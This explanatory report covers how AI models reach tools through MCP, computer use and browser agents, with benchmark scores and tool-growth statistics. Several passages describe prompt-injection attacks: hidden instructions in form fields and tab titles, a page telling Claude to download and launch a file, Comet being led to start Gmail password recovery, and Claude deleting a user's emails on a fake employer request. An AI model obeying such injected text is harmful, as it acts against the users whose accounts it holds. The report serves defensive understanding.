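The list of tools available to a model can change during a conversation. A server can notify the client that it has added, changed or removed a tool, and the host then fetches the new list and updates what the model can use.

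Under the Model Context Protocol's design principles, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host keeps the full conversation and sends each server only what it needs. This limits the data a server can collect, but the results from every server still end up in the same prompt. Text from one server can therefore lead the model to call another, as with plugins.

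### Local and remote servers

A local server runs on the user's machine. The host starts it as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it directly, without a login (Stack Overflow, 2026). The server takes any credentials it needs from its environment, such as a key the user has put in a settings file. Unless the user isolates it, a local server usually has the same rights as the user's other programs, so it may be able to read files that its tool descriptions don't mention.

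A remote server runs on another machine, usually one that belongs to the company offering the service, and the host reaches it over the internet. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out how the user gives it access:

1. The client sends a request without credentials. The server refuses it and names an authorisation server, which handles logins.
2. The client opens the user's browser, where the user logs in and approves the access.
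3. The authorisation server issues an access token, a string that the client attaches to every later request.

The token is valid only for that MCP server, which must reject tokens meant for other servers and must not pass tokens on. If a start-up runs the MCP server for another company's calendar, the start-up needs separate credentials to reach the calendar. The model doesn't need to see any of these credentials, but every call it makes uses the access that the user granted, even if an injected message prompted it.

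A token also has a scope, such as permission to read files but not to change them. If a call needs a permission the token lacks, the server can name it and the client can ask the user for a wider token. The client is supposed to request the old permissions again along with the new one, so access tends to grow during a task. The specification advises starting with the minimum. But authorisation is optional under the protocol, and some servers, including the one in OpenAI's example, require no login.

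Remote servers made MCP useful to people who don't install software for their assistants. As Anthropic's *Building agents that reach production systems with MCP* (2026) points out, only a remote server works with web, mobile and cloud-hosted agents alike. But users have less control over a remote server, because its operator can change a tool's code without anyone installing an update.

### What changed from function calling

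With function calling, a developer normally chooses the functions while writing the application, whereas an application that uses MCP retrieves a server's list of tools while running. A user can add a server to a finished application, and the server's author can later add tools to that server.

ChatGPT plugins already had outside authors, but OpenAI had to approve each plugin for its store. Anyone can write an MCP server, including people the model's maker has never heard of, and any host that lets users add their own servers can connect to it. Soria Parra and Li (2025), in *MCP Co-Creator on the Next Wave of LLM Innovation*, describe the protocol's purpose as letting people outside the original development team extend an AI application.

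A server also isn't tied to one model. OpenAI's *New tools and features in the Responses API* (2025) announced support for all remote MCP servers on 21 May 2025, for models that included the GPT-4o series. OpenAI had released the first GPT-4o in May 2024, six months before MCP existed, so tests before that release could have included similar tools attached through function calling, but not an MCP server. A server written for older models can also work with a new one without changes, provided that the host and server still share a version of the protocol. The example in OpenAI's current guide uses GPT-6.2 Astra. The server may then be more useful, or more dangerous, because the new model is better at using it.

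MCP mainly makes it easier to add what Sharkey and colleagues call affordances; it doesn't itself make a model better at using tools. A very long list of tools can hinder the model, because the descriptions take up room in the prompt. Anthropic now offers a tool search that lets the model look up descriptions when it needs them. In the company's tests, this usually cut the text used for descriptions by more than 85%. With tool search, the opening prompt no longer shows every tool the model can call, so anyone recording a tested configuration has to save the searchable catalogue as well.

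### From Anthropic's release to a shared standard

Anthropic published MCP on 25 November 2024. The release included the specification, software development kits, and support for local servers in Claude's desktop app. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), it also came with ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub, Git, the Postgres database and Puppeteer, which controls a web browser. The payments company Block was one of the first adopters, and several makers of coding tools, including Zed, Replit and Sourcegraph, were working on support.

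The second version of the specification, dated 26 March 2025, added remote servers and authorisation. On the same day, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would support the protocol, first in its kit for building agents and later in ChatGPT's desktop app and OpenAI's API. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025) found this notable because Anthropic was OpenAI's best-funded start-up rival. OpenAI's support also made the protocol much more attractive to services, since one server could now reach both companies' customers.

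Google followed in April. Neowin reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said Gemini would support MCP. In May, Google (2025) announced that its Gemini API and software kit were compatible with MCP tools, and Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub joined MCP's steering committee. Windows Central's *This new tech could be for AI agents what HTML was* (2025) lists the Microsoft products due to get support, including GitHub, Copilot Studio and Windows 11, which could extend MCP beyond chat assistants and coding tools to an operating system.

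In July 2025, MCP's maintainers set out how anyone could propose changes to the protocol. In September they opened a preview of the MCP Registry, a public catalogue of servers, though a server doesn't have to be listed there to work.

On 9 December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund within the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI co-founded the fund, with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Bloomberg (Anthropic, *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, 2025). By then, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers. The next day, Google announced official MCP support for its own services (Bachman and Berenberg, *Announcing Model Context Protocol (MCP) support for Google services*, 2025), so it now supplied tools through the protocol as well as models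 that could use them.

The donation changed who owns the protocol more than who runs it. The foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while MCP's maintainers keep control of its technical direction, according to MCP's announcement. For a company deciding whether to build on MCP, the main benefit is that a competitor no longer owns it.

### The specification of July 2026

The Model Context Protocol (2024) specification described a "stateful session protocol". The client and server opened each connection with a handshake, in which they agreed on a version and exchanged details of the features they supported. Both stored this information until the connection closed. Jaiswal (2026) explains in *MCP 2026-07-28* that the design suited its original setting, a single application communicating with a program on the same computer.

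MCP's sessions worked badly for large remote services. A company with many users runs copies of its server on many machines and spreads requests among them. Later requests in a session must then go back to the machine that stores it, or all the machines must share the data for every session. Soria Parra told the MLOps Community that the problems became clear when very large operators tried to run MCP on thousands or tens of thousands of machines.

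The fifth version, released on 28 July 2026, removes the handshake and makes the protocol stateless. Each request contains everything needed to process it, including the protocol version and the client's supported features, so any copy of the server can answer. A client can send an optional `server/discover` request to find out a server's features in advance. The steps in the calendar example stay the same.

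A server that needs to connect one call with the next now gives the model an identifier to send back. For instance, a shop's server can create a basket and return its identifier, which the model includes when it adds an item. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement argues that this works better than a hidden session because the model can see the identifier and pass it from one tool to another. However, the model could also pass the wrong identifier, or one supplied by an attacker. The specification therefore advises servers with logins to check on every call that the user is allowed to use the basket.

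The new version also makes tool lists more predictable. A list can still change over time and depend on what the user has authorised, but it can't differ between connections or change as a side effect of another request. Two testers with the same permissions should get the same list if they request it at the same time. This makes it easier to record which tools a model had in a test, though the record may soon be out of date.

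Several of the changes to authorisation prevent a client from giving credentials to the wrong party. Previously, a client using several authorisation servers could confuse them and send a login code from one to another. Authorisation servers should now identify themselves when they return a code, and the client must check any identity given before using the code. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also bars clients from reusing their registration credentials with a different authorisation server. The older method by which clients registered themselves is being phased out in favour of one that identifies each client by a web address where the client publishes its details.

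Servers can also ask for confirmation more easily. They used to need an open connection to ask the user a question during a call. Now the server returns its question as the result, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. The database company Supabase, whose server already ran without sessions, plans to use this to have users confirm the cost of a new project or approve a query that would delete data.

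These measures establish which program is connecting and what the user has allowed it to do, but not whether the user wanted a particular call. In Rehberger's attack, the user had given Zapier access to the mailbox, so checking the token would have found nothing wrong. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* describes all the authorisation changes as worthwhile but points out that the specification doesn't cover the identity of agents, permission for individual requests, delegation or audit records. Tigera is a security vendor with an interest in such gaps, but the specification supports its criticism about individual requests, since it recommends asking the user but doesn't require it.

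Easier authorisation can also widen access. An extension for businesses that appeared in June 2026 lets an administrator approve a server once for a whole organisation. In Claude, employees then find the server connected when they first log in, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The organisation can control access in one place, but the assistant may reach a company system that the employee never chose to connect.

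### Direct APIs and command lines

Developers can connect a model to a service without MCP. Most online services already have an API, an interface through which other programs can use them, and MCP servers often just pass requests on to it. A model that can write and run code can call the API directly. Many services also have command-line programs, which a model with access to a shell can run. These programs are fast, and many existed long before MCP.

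Anthropic accepts much of this argument. It recommends direct calls when one agent uses one service and command-line programs for work on a local machine, and it concedes that MCP takes slightly more effort at the start. One of its examples of a well-designed MCP server also supports the sceptics. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, offers about 2,500 API operations through a server with only two tools, `search` and `execute`. The model looks up the operations it needs and writes a short script, which the server runs against the API. MCP provides the connection and login, and the script does the work.

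Anthropic replies that the alternatives stop working well as the number of agents and services grows. Direct calls again require a separate adapter for every pair of agent and service, each with its own login and tool descriptions. A command-line program needs a shell and a file system, which many web, mobile and cloud products don't give the model, and it often keeps its credentials in a file on disk. Anthropic created MCP and has an interest in its success, but its rivals adopted the protocol too, which suggests that they saw a similar advantage. Anthropic also expects mature services to offer all three routes.

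Sceptics are right that MCP adds little to what an agent can reach if it already has a shell, an internet connection and the necessary credentials. The shell may well allow more than a server's list of tools does. The case for MCP is stronger for people who use an assistant on a phone or in a browser. They have no shell to give the model and may not know what an API is, but they can choose a service from a directory and log in. MCP therefore matters more for how many people connect their accounts than for what the most capable agents can do. It's hard to say how much the protocol increased that number, because companies would probably have built adapters for the most popular assistants anyway.

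## Browser agents and computer use

Function calling, plugins and MCP all depend on someone writing a description of the tool for the model. Plenty of software has no such description, including old booking systems, suppliers' portals and companies' internal dashboards. With computer use, a model operates these programs through the screen, as people do. It receives screenshots and returns clicks and keystrokes. A browser agent works in much the same way but only inside a web browser, where it may also read the structure of the page.

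### The screenshot and action loop

Anthropic released computer use as a public beta on 22 October 2024, together with a new version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model. Willison (2024), in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*, describes how it worked on the first day. Anthropic provided the model, and developers set up the computer for it to control. The developer's program sent Claude the user's request and a screenshot, and Claude returned a command, such as a click at a certain point. The program carried out the command, sent a new screenshot and repeated the process, which is the function-calling loop with one very general function.

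Claude's main new skill was locating things on the screen. Earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't reliably give the coordinates of a button in a screenshot. According to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, Claude works out where to click by counting pixels across and down the image, and learning to do this accurately was critical. Anthropic trained Claude on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access. The company's researchers were surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to other software.

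Suppose a user, Sam Reed, wants to have lunch with Anya at a restaurant that takes bookings only through a form on its website. Sam asks for a table for two at noon on Tuesday 8 December 2026. The screen is 1,280 pixels wide and 800 high, and the model gives each position as its distances from the left and top edges. The commands below follow the notation in *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for computer use.

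| What the screenshot shows | What the model returns |
|---|---|
| A booking form, already set to two guests | `click(640, 240)`, on the "Name" box |
| A cursor in the "Name" box | `write('Sam Reed')` |
| The name filled in | `click(640, 310)`, on the "Date" box |
| A calendar for December | `click(588, 452)`, on the 8th |
| The date filled in, with tables free at 11:30 and 12:30 | A question to Sam, who chooses 12:30 |
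| The same page | `click(700, 380)`, on "12:30" |
| A completed form | `click(640, 520)`, on the "Reserve" button |
| A page confirming the booking | `DONE`, which ends the task |

A booking function might have needed one call, but the form took six actions and a question. Each action depends on the screen still matching the last screenshot. If an advertisement loads and pushes the form down, the click meant for "Reserve" lands on something else. Anthropic compared Claude's view to a flipbook and warned that Claude could miss brief notifications. The first version also struggled with scrolling, dragging and zooming. While Anthropic's staff were filming a demonstration, Claude accidentally stopped the screen recording, and they lost all the footage.

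### Pixels and page structure

A program can also describe the screen to a model in text. A browser keeps a structured list of everything on a page, called the Document Object Model (DOM). Operating systems offer an accessibility tree, which lists buttons, text boxes and other elements with their labels and positions. Screen readers for blind people rely on this tree. With such a list, the model can look up the box labelled "Name" and read its coordinates instead of estimating them from a picture.

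In 2024 some models performed very differently depending on how they were shown the screen. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4 completed 12.24% of their tasks using only the accessibility tree. GPT-4V, the version that could read images, completed 5.26% from screenshots alone and 12.17% with both. But Google's Gemini Pro Vision did worse with both (3.48%) than with screenshots alone (5.80%).

The tree has practical drawbacks too. Some programs don't support it well, and the raw tree could run to millions of tokens, so Xie and colleagues had to filter it heavily. They expected screenshots alone to be the best approach in the long run, because a screenshot doesn't depend on support from the program it shows.

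Products often combine visual and text-based browsing. ChatGPT agent, for example, had a visual browser for clicking around websites and a text browser for reading large amounts of material. When OpenAI released its Atlas browser, it advised website owners to add ARIA tags, labels originally meant for accessibility software, so that its agent could use their sites more easily.

Page structure also gives attackers places to hide text. Anthropic's testers put instructions in form fields that people can't see, in web addresses and in the titles of browser tabs. A user who watches the agent's every click may be unable to notice them.

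### One interface for all software

Anthropic presented computer use as a way to "make the model fit the tools" that people already use, whereas developers had previously made special tools to fit the model. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) similarly describes the screen, mouse and keyboard as a universal interface, which lets a model use the many programs that have no API.

A model with computer use operates every program through the same interface, so there is no separate integration to review for each one. By contrast, OpenAI could read a plugin's manifest before approving it, and anyone can request an MCP server's list of tools. The description of Anthropic's computer tool began "Use a mouse and keyboard to interact with a computer", and was the same whether the screen showed a calculator or a payroll system. What the model could do depended on which programs were installed and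 which accounts were logged in, so a record of a tested configuration would have to include both.

The available programs can also change during a task. When Willison tried the beta, Claude used Ubuntu's package manager to install ffmpeg, a video-processing program. In the terms of Sharkey and colleagues, anything ffmpeg can do had been a reachable capability from the start.

Computer use also makes it harder to require approval for risky actions. In the calendar example, the developer's code could ask the user before every call to `create_event`. In the restaurant example, the code receives `click(640, 520)`, which looks like any other click. Someone or something has to interpret the screen to determine that this click makes a booking. Developers have mostly trained the model to stop and ask, or added a second model to check its actions. They can also block whole websites, which is simpler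 but much less precise.

Computer use required new training, and Anthropic assessed the new version's risks before release. But it kept the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it had already given to a model in June 2024. Only the date in the identifier that developers use distinguished the two, so a reader who saw a test result for "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" would need the date to know whether the model could operate a computer. Willison was one of many people who complained about the naming.

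### Agents with a browser of their own

The early products differed mainly in whose computer the model controlled. With Anthropic's beta, the developer chose the machine, and Claude could potentially use any file, program or account on it. The developer's code carried out each action, so the developer had to add any confirmation step. AI Agent Index's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)* notes that Anthropic recommended a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the user's own. Rehberger, who had found the plugin attacks, soon showed the need for this precaution with a web page that simply told Claude to download a file called "Support Tool" and launch it.

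With Operator, released on 23 January 2025 to US subscribers to its Pro plan, OpenAI supplied the computer as well. The browser ran remotely, apart from the user's own browser and files. To use an account, the user took control of the remote browser and typed in the password, and OpenAI took no screenshots in the meantime. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) lists the other safeguards:

- Operator should ask for approval before a significant action, such as placing an order or sending an email.
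- It should decline bank transactions and high-stakes decisions, such as whom to hire.
- On email and financial sites, the user had to watch it work.
- A second model watched for suspicious behaviour and could pause the task.

OpenAI also blocked many gambling and adult sites, along with drug and gun retailers. Unlike the first two safeguards, a blocklist works even if the model doesn't behave as it was trained to.

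Operator was often too unreliable to run unsupervised. In OpenAI's trials, it succeeded ten times out of ten at entering a shopping list in a to-do app, but only three times out of ten at finding a townhouse that met a buyer's requirements. In one search for a concert hall, its success rate rose from three in ten to eight in ten when the user spelled out the hours and mentioned the site's filters.

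ChatGPT agent replaced Operator on 17 July 2025 and was also available on cheaper subscription plans. It had a remote computer with two browsers and a command line that had limited internet access. It could also read from accounts the user had connected, such as Gmail or GitHub. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), these connections only supplied information, so the user still had to log in through the agent's browser before it could act on those sites. The agent was supposed to ask before purchases and other consequential actions, required supervision for tasks such as sending email, and refused bank transfers. OpenAI said that, even with stronger safeguards, the extra tools and larger audience made it riskier overall than Operator.

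Google released Gemini 2.5 Computer Use to developers in October 2025. As with Anthropic's beta, developers supplied the browser and ran the loop. Google designed the model mainly for browsers rather than whole desktops. The model could mark certain actions, such as a purchase, as needing the user's confirmation.

### Agents in the user's own browser

An agent that works in the user's everyday browser often doesn't need to ask for passwords because the user is already logged in. This saves time, but a successful prompt injection can then reach those accounts at once.

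Perplexity, an AI search company, released Comet, a browser with an AI agent, in July 2025. According to *Anthropic's auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns*, researchers found that an injected instruction could make Comet start the password-recovery process for a user's Gmail account.

Anthropic began more cautiously in August 2025 with Claude for Chrome, a browser extension offered to 1,000 subscribers. Claude could read pages, click and fill in forms on sites the user allowed. It asked before publishing, buying or sharing personal data, unless the user chose an experimental autonomous mode, which kept some safeguards for very sensitive actions. Anthropic also blocked financial services, adult content and pirated material altogether, according to its *Piloting Claude for Chrome*.

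OpenAI released Atlas, a complete browser for Macs, on 21 October 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) states that its agent could work on logged-in sites but couldn't run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or open other programs. Willison noted that the agent also couldn't use saved passwords or autofill. It paused on sensitive sites, such as banking sites, until the user was watching, and users could run it logged out of all sites. ChatGPT agent, by contrast, could run code and download files but started without the logins in the user's browser. OpenAI has since discontinued Atlas.

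The Chrome extension, now named Claude in Chrome, became available on every paid Claude plan in 2026. It no longer needs the user's approval for every action. A classifier, a separate model trained to identify unacceptable actions, compares each step with the user's request and blocks any that don't match. Users can switch back to manual approval. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* recommends the extension for internal dashboards, old systems and vendors' portals that have no connection to Claude. These have no MCP server that a security team could examine first.

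### Always-on agents in late 2026

The agents of 2025 usually started working when a user gave them a task. In autumn 2026, three companies released agents that keep working between conversations. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* that Meta launched Muse on 8 September, OpenAI presented Dots on 29 September, and Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet on 21 October.

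Dots combine the interfaces described so far. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI gives every Dot a browser and a computer in the cloud, and that plugins can link it to over 4,000 apps. Where no plugin exists, the Dot can try the website. Users can reach the same agent through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams, and it can suggest next steps or complete them while the user is away. Muse has similar reach, with access to emails, logins and calendar events, and in some cases to phone notifications (Parvez, 2026, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*).

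The three launches fell within about six weeks. OpenAI soon extended Dots from its more expensive plans to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month, on 2 December. Faisal notes that this made Dots the first of the three to reach consumers in Europe.

Dots ask for approval before sensitive actions. But Operator's other main safeguard, having the user watch, doesn't suit an agent that works while the user is away. Companies have therefore turned to automatic checks, such as the classifier in Claude in Chrome. OpenAI added one called Auto-Review to ChatGPT Work, an agent for long office tasks that it released in mid-2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI pairs its GPT-5.6 public rollout with ChatGPT Work* reports that, according to OpenAI, Auto-Review blocked every attempt to extract protected data in adversarial testing.

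### OSWorld scores, 2024 to 2026

OSWorld measures how well a model can operate a computer. It consists of 369 tasks on Ubuntu, using ordinary programs such as Chrome, a spreadsheet, a mail client and an image editor. Each task starts from a prepared state, often with files already open, and ends with a script that inspects the machine. If the task is to delete Amazon's cookies, for example, the script checks that they are gone from the browser. The model can therefore use any method that produces the right result. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, and the model passes those by identifying them as impossible.

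Xie and colleagues describe each task as a partially observable Markov decision process. Each action moves the computer to a new state, but the model receives only an observation of that state, such as a screenshot. It has to infer the rest, including what a hidden window contains or whether a file was saved.

In the original OSWorld study, computer science students who hadn't used the programs before completed 72.36% of the tasks, usually in about two minutes each, while the best model completed 12.24%. The table shows how scores have changed since then. Its early 2026 figures come from Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)* and its August figures from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). OSWorld-Verified is a revised version of the benchmark.

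| Date of report | System | Benchmark | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OSWorld | 14.9% |
| January 2025 | Computer-Using Agent, the model behind Operator | OSWorld | 38.1% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | OSWorld-Verified | 66.3% |
| May 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OSWorld-Verified | 72.5% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.4 | OSWorld-Verified | 75% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld-Verified | 83.5% |
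| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | OSWorld-Verified | 86.0% |
| August 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | OSWorld-Verified | 90.2% |

Models passed the students' score in the first half of 2026. Test conditions varied, so small differences in score mean little. Xie and colleagues allowed 15 steps per task, whereas Fable 5 had up to 100. Extra steps raised Claude's score from 14.9% to 22.0% in October 2024, according to Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024). But effects like this are too small to explain a rise from 14.9% to 86.0%. Fable 5 reached 86.0% without the accessibility tree, and Xie and colleagues had predicted that models would eventually manage without it.

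The scores also come from tests with fewer restraints than the products have. In a sample task that OpenAI published in January 2025, the prompt gave the model "full authority to execute any action without my permission" and told it that nobody would be watching. In Operator, the model was supposed to stop and ask the user for permission. The benchmark is therefore a better guide to what a model can do with a computer than to how a product will behave.

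Most OSWorld tasks are short, so a model that scores well may still fail at work that takes hours. XLANG Lab and its collaborators built *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) to test longer work. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the model has to file an expense claim by following a tutorial, finding the right amount among messy receipts, tracing the order through email and bank records, and reacting to a new email that arrives partway through. It must also notice an inconsistency and ask the user about it.

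Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of these tasks, compared with 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. With partial credit for intermediate results, it scored 54.8%. The researchers found that models usually failed because they forgot constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, or didn't check their work. They rarely failed at clicking or typing.

Newer models do much better. On Steel.dev's leaderboard, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 completes 32.0% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 completes 41.7%, though Anthropic changed some tasks and their grading for its run. GPT-6 Astra, the model that powered Dots at launch, earned 72.6% in partial credit on a subset of the tasks. It took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and earned 65.7%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Partial credit overstates an agent's usefulness if users need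 the whole job done, since an expense claim with the wrong amount may be worse than none.

The rise in these scores matters for safety even where nobody adds a tool. On a machine that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could barely operate in 2024, Fable 5 can do far more with the same programs and logins.

### Prompt injection in browser agents

A browser agent reads whatever a website shows it, including advertisements and comments from strangers, and it can click, type and send. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* cites this combination as the reason browsers make prompt injection worse.

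Before the Chrome pilot in August 2025, Anthropic tested Claude with 123 cases based on 29 attack scenarios. All the tests used autonomous mode, so no user could refuse an action. Without Anthropic's safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one, Claude deleted the user's emails after receiving a message that appeared to come from the user's employer, which requested the deletion for "mailbox hygiene" and claimed that no further confirmation was necessary.

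Anthropic then improved the instructions Claude receives before each task, blocked risky categories of site, and began adding classifiers to detect suspicious text. The attack success rate fell to 11.2%. For four browser-specific attack types, tested separately and including the hidden form fields, it fell from 35.7% to zero. Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that such agents should be released without complete protection. Anthropic didn't recommend autonomous mode, so the figure overstates the danger to users who read each confirmation carefully, though it is more accurate for users who click through without reading.

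In November 2025 Anthropic reported an attack success rate of about 1% against Claude Opus 4.5 with new safeguards. The attacker was a program that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic still considered 1% a meaningful risk.

By the general release in 2026, no attack in the pilot's original test succeeded against Anthropic's newest models, even without the extra safeguards. Anthropic replaced that test with stronger attacks from professional security testers. The new safeguards use probes to screen web content for injections before Claude acts on it, and the classifier to check each action. The rates below include only attacks that reached the model.

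| Model | No extra safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7%, with the best available in November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0%, with probes and the action classifier |
| Claude Fable 5 | Not reported | 0.3%, with probes and the action classifier |

The results for Opus 4.5 show how much such a figure depends on the attacks used. The model had let through about 1% of an automated attacker's attempts, but it let through roughly one in six of the testers' attacks, even with its November safeguards. Some settings and the grading had also changed, but Anthropic had written in November that human researchers consistently find more creative attacks than automated systems do.

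In the current test, about 0.3% of attacks succeeded against Fable 5 with every safeguard on, and Anthropic found that all the successful ones were in low-severity scenarios. Real attackers can study the safeguards and keep only the attacks that work, so their success rate could be higher. Even at 0.3%, an attack that reached many thousands of users would succeed against some of them.

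## How fast the supply and use of tools grew

Companies rarely publish how many tools they have connected to their models. MCP tools have a partial public record because many developers put their servers' code on GitHub and distribute it through public package libraries. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, used these records to estimate which tools existed for AI agents and which ones developers installed. AISI's *How are AI Agents used?* reports 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026.

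### How AISI counted and classified the tools

The institute's researchers searched GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, the site's equivalent of a like. They added entries from two well-known lists and the catalogue of Smithery, a marketplace for servers, for a total of 73,338 candidates. They removed duplicates, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to discard documentation and unrelated code, and kept only servers whose descriptions clearly defined their tools. That left 19,388 servers, with an average of about nine tools each.

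By this count, the number of public tools rose 36-fold in 13 months, from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026, doubling roughly every two and a half months. The early figures are uncertain because the researchers dated each tool by when its server was created but read the descriptions later, in October 2025 or February 2026. A tool added in June 2025 to a server from January therefore counts as a January tool, which makes growth look slower than it was. The count also omits servers deleted before the researchers looked, which makes growth look faster.

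Claude also sorted the tools into three types, using each tool's name, description and inputs. Perception tools gather information (e.g. by reading a file), reasoning tools process it (e.g. by calculating statistics), and action tools change something (e.g. by editing a file or placing a trade). To check the sorting, 14 people with advanced degrees in machine learning each classified 100 items without seeing Claude's answers. Their answers matched Claude's 81% of the time.

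To estimate use, the researchers took monthly downloads from NPM and PyPI, the main public libraries of JavaScript and Python packages. They could match these figures to only 3,854 servers, about a fifth of the total. They had no record of which tools people used after installing a server, so they counted each download of a server once for every tool it offered. If a mail server has six tools that change the mailbox and four that only read it, each download adds six to the count for action tools and four to the count for perception tools, even if the user only searches old messages.

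### From reading to acting

Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months. The institute's online summary gives the starting share as 24%, but the full paper has 27% throughout, and both end at 65%. Either starting figure is uncertain, because monthly downloads were only about 80,000 in January 2025, compared with 14 million in February 2026, and a few popular servers could have shifted the early shares considerably.

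Only 36% of published tools were action tools, which can change things, while 51% were perception tools, which read information. Yet developers mostly installed servers that included action tools. The shift toward action tools was stronger still for servers from registered companies, where the action share of downloads rose from 21% to 71%.

AISI also separated narrow tools, which work with one service or database, from general-purpose tools such as browsers and computer control. General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, while their share of published servers stayed at roughly a fifth. About 95% of general-purpose downloads involved action tools. This classification is less reliable than the previous one because human reviewers agreed with Claude's labels on only 72% of servers.

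Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of published tools and 90% of downloads. The download share partly reflects the source of the data, because programmers are the people who install packages from NPM and PyPI. On Smithery, whose figures include servers that run remotely, the share was about 80%. Much of what action tools do is also software work, such as editing files, running code and operating a browser, often to test a website. The 65% figure for action tools therefore does not show that agents spend most of their time sending emails or spending money.

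AISI counted 46 servers that could make payments in January 2025 and over 1,200 a year later. The full paper, which has one more month of data, gives 1,578 for February 2026. Many of these servers handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer can be impossible to reverse. But the number of payment servers grew about as fast as the number of public tools overall, so these figures don't show that developers were turning towards payments. AISI also compared the number of action tools for each occupation with how serious workers say the consequences of their decisions are. Several high-stakes financial jobs had more tools than expected from the overall pattern. In medicine, the tools tended to support lower-stakes parts of the job, such as processing images, rather than authorising prescriptions.

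AI also helped to write many of the servers. The researchers looked for traces in each project's first month, such as a change credited to Claude Code or a settings file for a coding agent. The share of new servers with such traces rose from 6% in January 2025 to 55% in January 2026 and 62% in February. The true share is probably higher. A commercial AI-text detector flagged the descriptions of 85 out of 197 projects as AI-written, and the search for traces had caught only 24 of those 85. However, part of the rise could come from coding agents labelling their work more consistently.

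AISI infers that human effort no longer limits how quickly people can create tools. If so, the number of published tools will become a worse guide to demand, since publishing one takes little effort. An agent that can write a tool when it needs one may also never publish it.

### SDK downloads and tool calls

The protocol's maintainers publish figures that run to November 2026. They count downloads of MCP's software development kits (SDKs), the code libraries that developers use to build servers and the applications that connect to them. Soria Parra and Delimarsky report more than 90 million downloads in November 2025 and more than 700 million in the 30 days to 23 November 2026. If growth was steady, the doubling time in months was

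12 × ln 2 ÷ ln(700 ÷ 90) ≈ 4.1.

Both figures are lower bounds, but the result isn't very sensitive to them. Starting from the 97 million monthly downloads that Anthropic reported in late 2025 gives 4.2 months.

Downloads probably grew faster early in the year and more slowly later. At a constant growth rate, they would have totaled somewhat less than 4 billion for the year, but Soria Parra and Delimarsky report more than 4.5 billion. The annual total may also include some downloads missing from the monthly figures, which cover five SDKs but include two of them, C# and Rust, only where data is available.

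SDK downloads are also a poor measure of how many people use a tool. Software teams commonly rebuild and test their programs on fresh machines, and each build can download the SDK again. A team that does this 50 times a day may add 50 downloads a day without gaining any users. Coding agents that start work on a new virtual machine have the same effect. Conversely, a company can download the SDK once, keep a copy, and run a server that millions of people use.

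Counts of tool calls avoid this problem. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that MCP calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 were 98 times their January level, which means they doubled about once a month. At their average growth rate for the year, SDK downloads would have grown only a little more than threefold in those seven months.

The foundation has reason to promote MCP. It gives no absolute number of calls, so the January level may have been very low. A single request can also produce several calls. For example, asking ChatGPT to prepare for a meeting may trigger separate calls to a calendar, Slack, a mailbox and Google Drive. OpenAI was changing ChatGPT at the time. It opened its new plugin directory in July and was extending MCP support to tools that take actions. If ChatGPT started using already connected tools more often, calls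 would have risen without anyone granting new access.

Figures from two service providers suggest that changes to ChatGPT weren't the only cause of the rise. Resend, which sends email for software developers, had twice as many MCP calls in August as in July and passed a million a month. Railway, which hosts applications, reported that its daily MCP users grew by more than 500% over the same period.

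### Why counts of servers disagree

Nobody has a complete list of MCP servers, and marketplaces differ in what they include. For *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected listings from six marketplaces between July and September 2025. The listings totaled 47,426 servers, of which 16,950 remained after the researchers removed duplicates.

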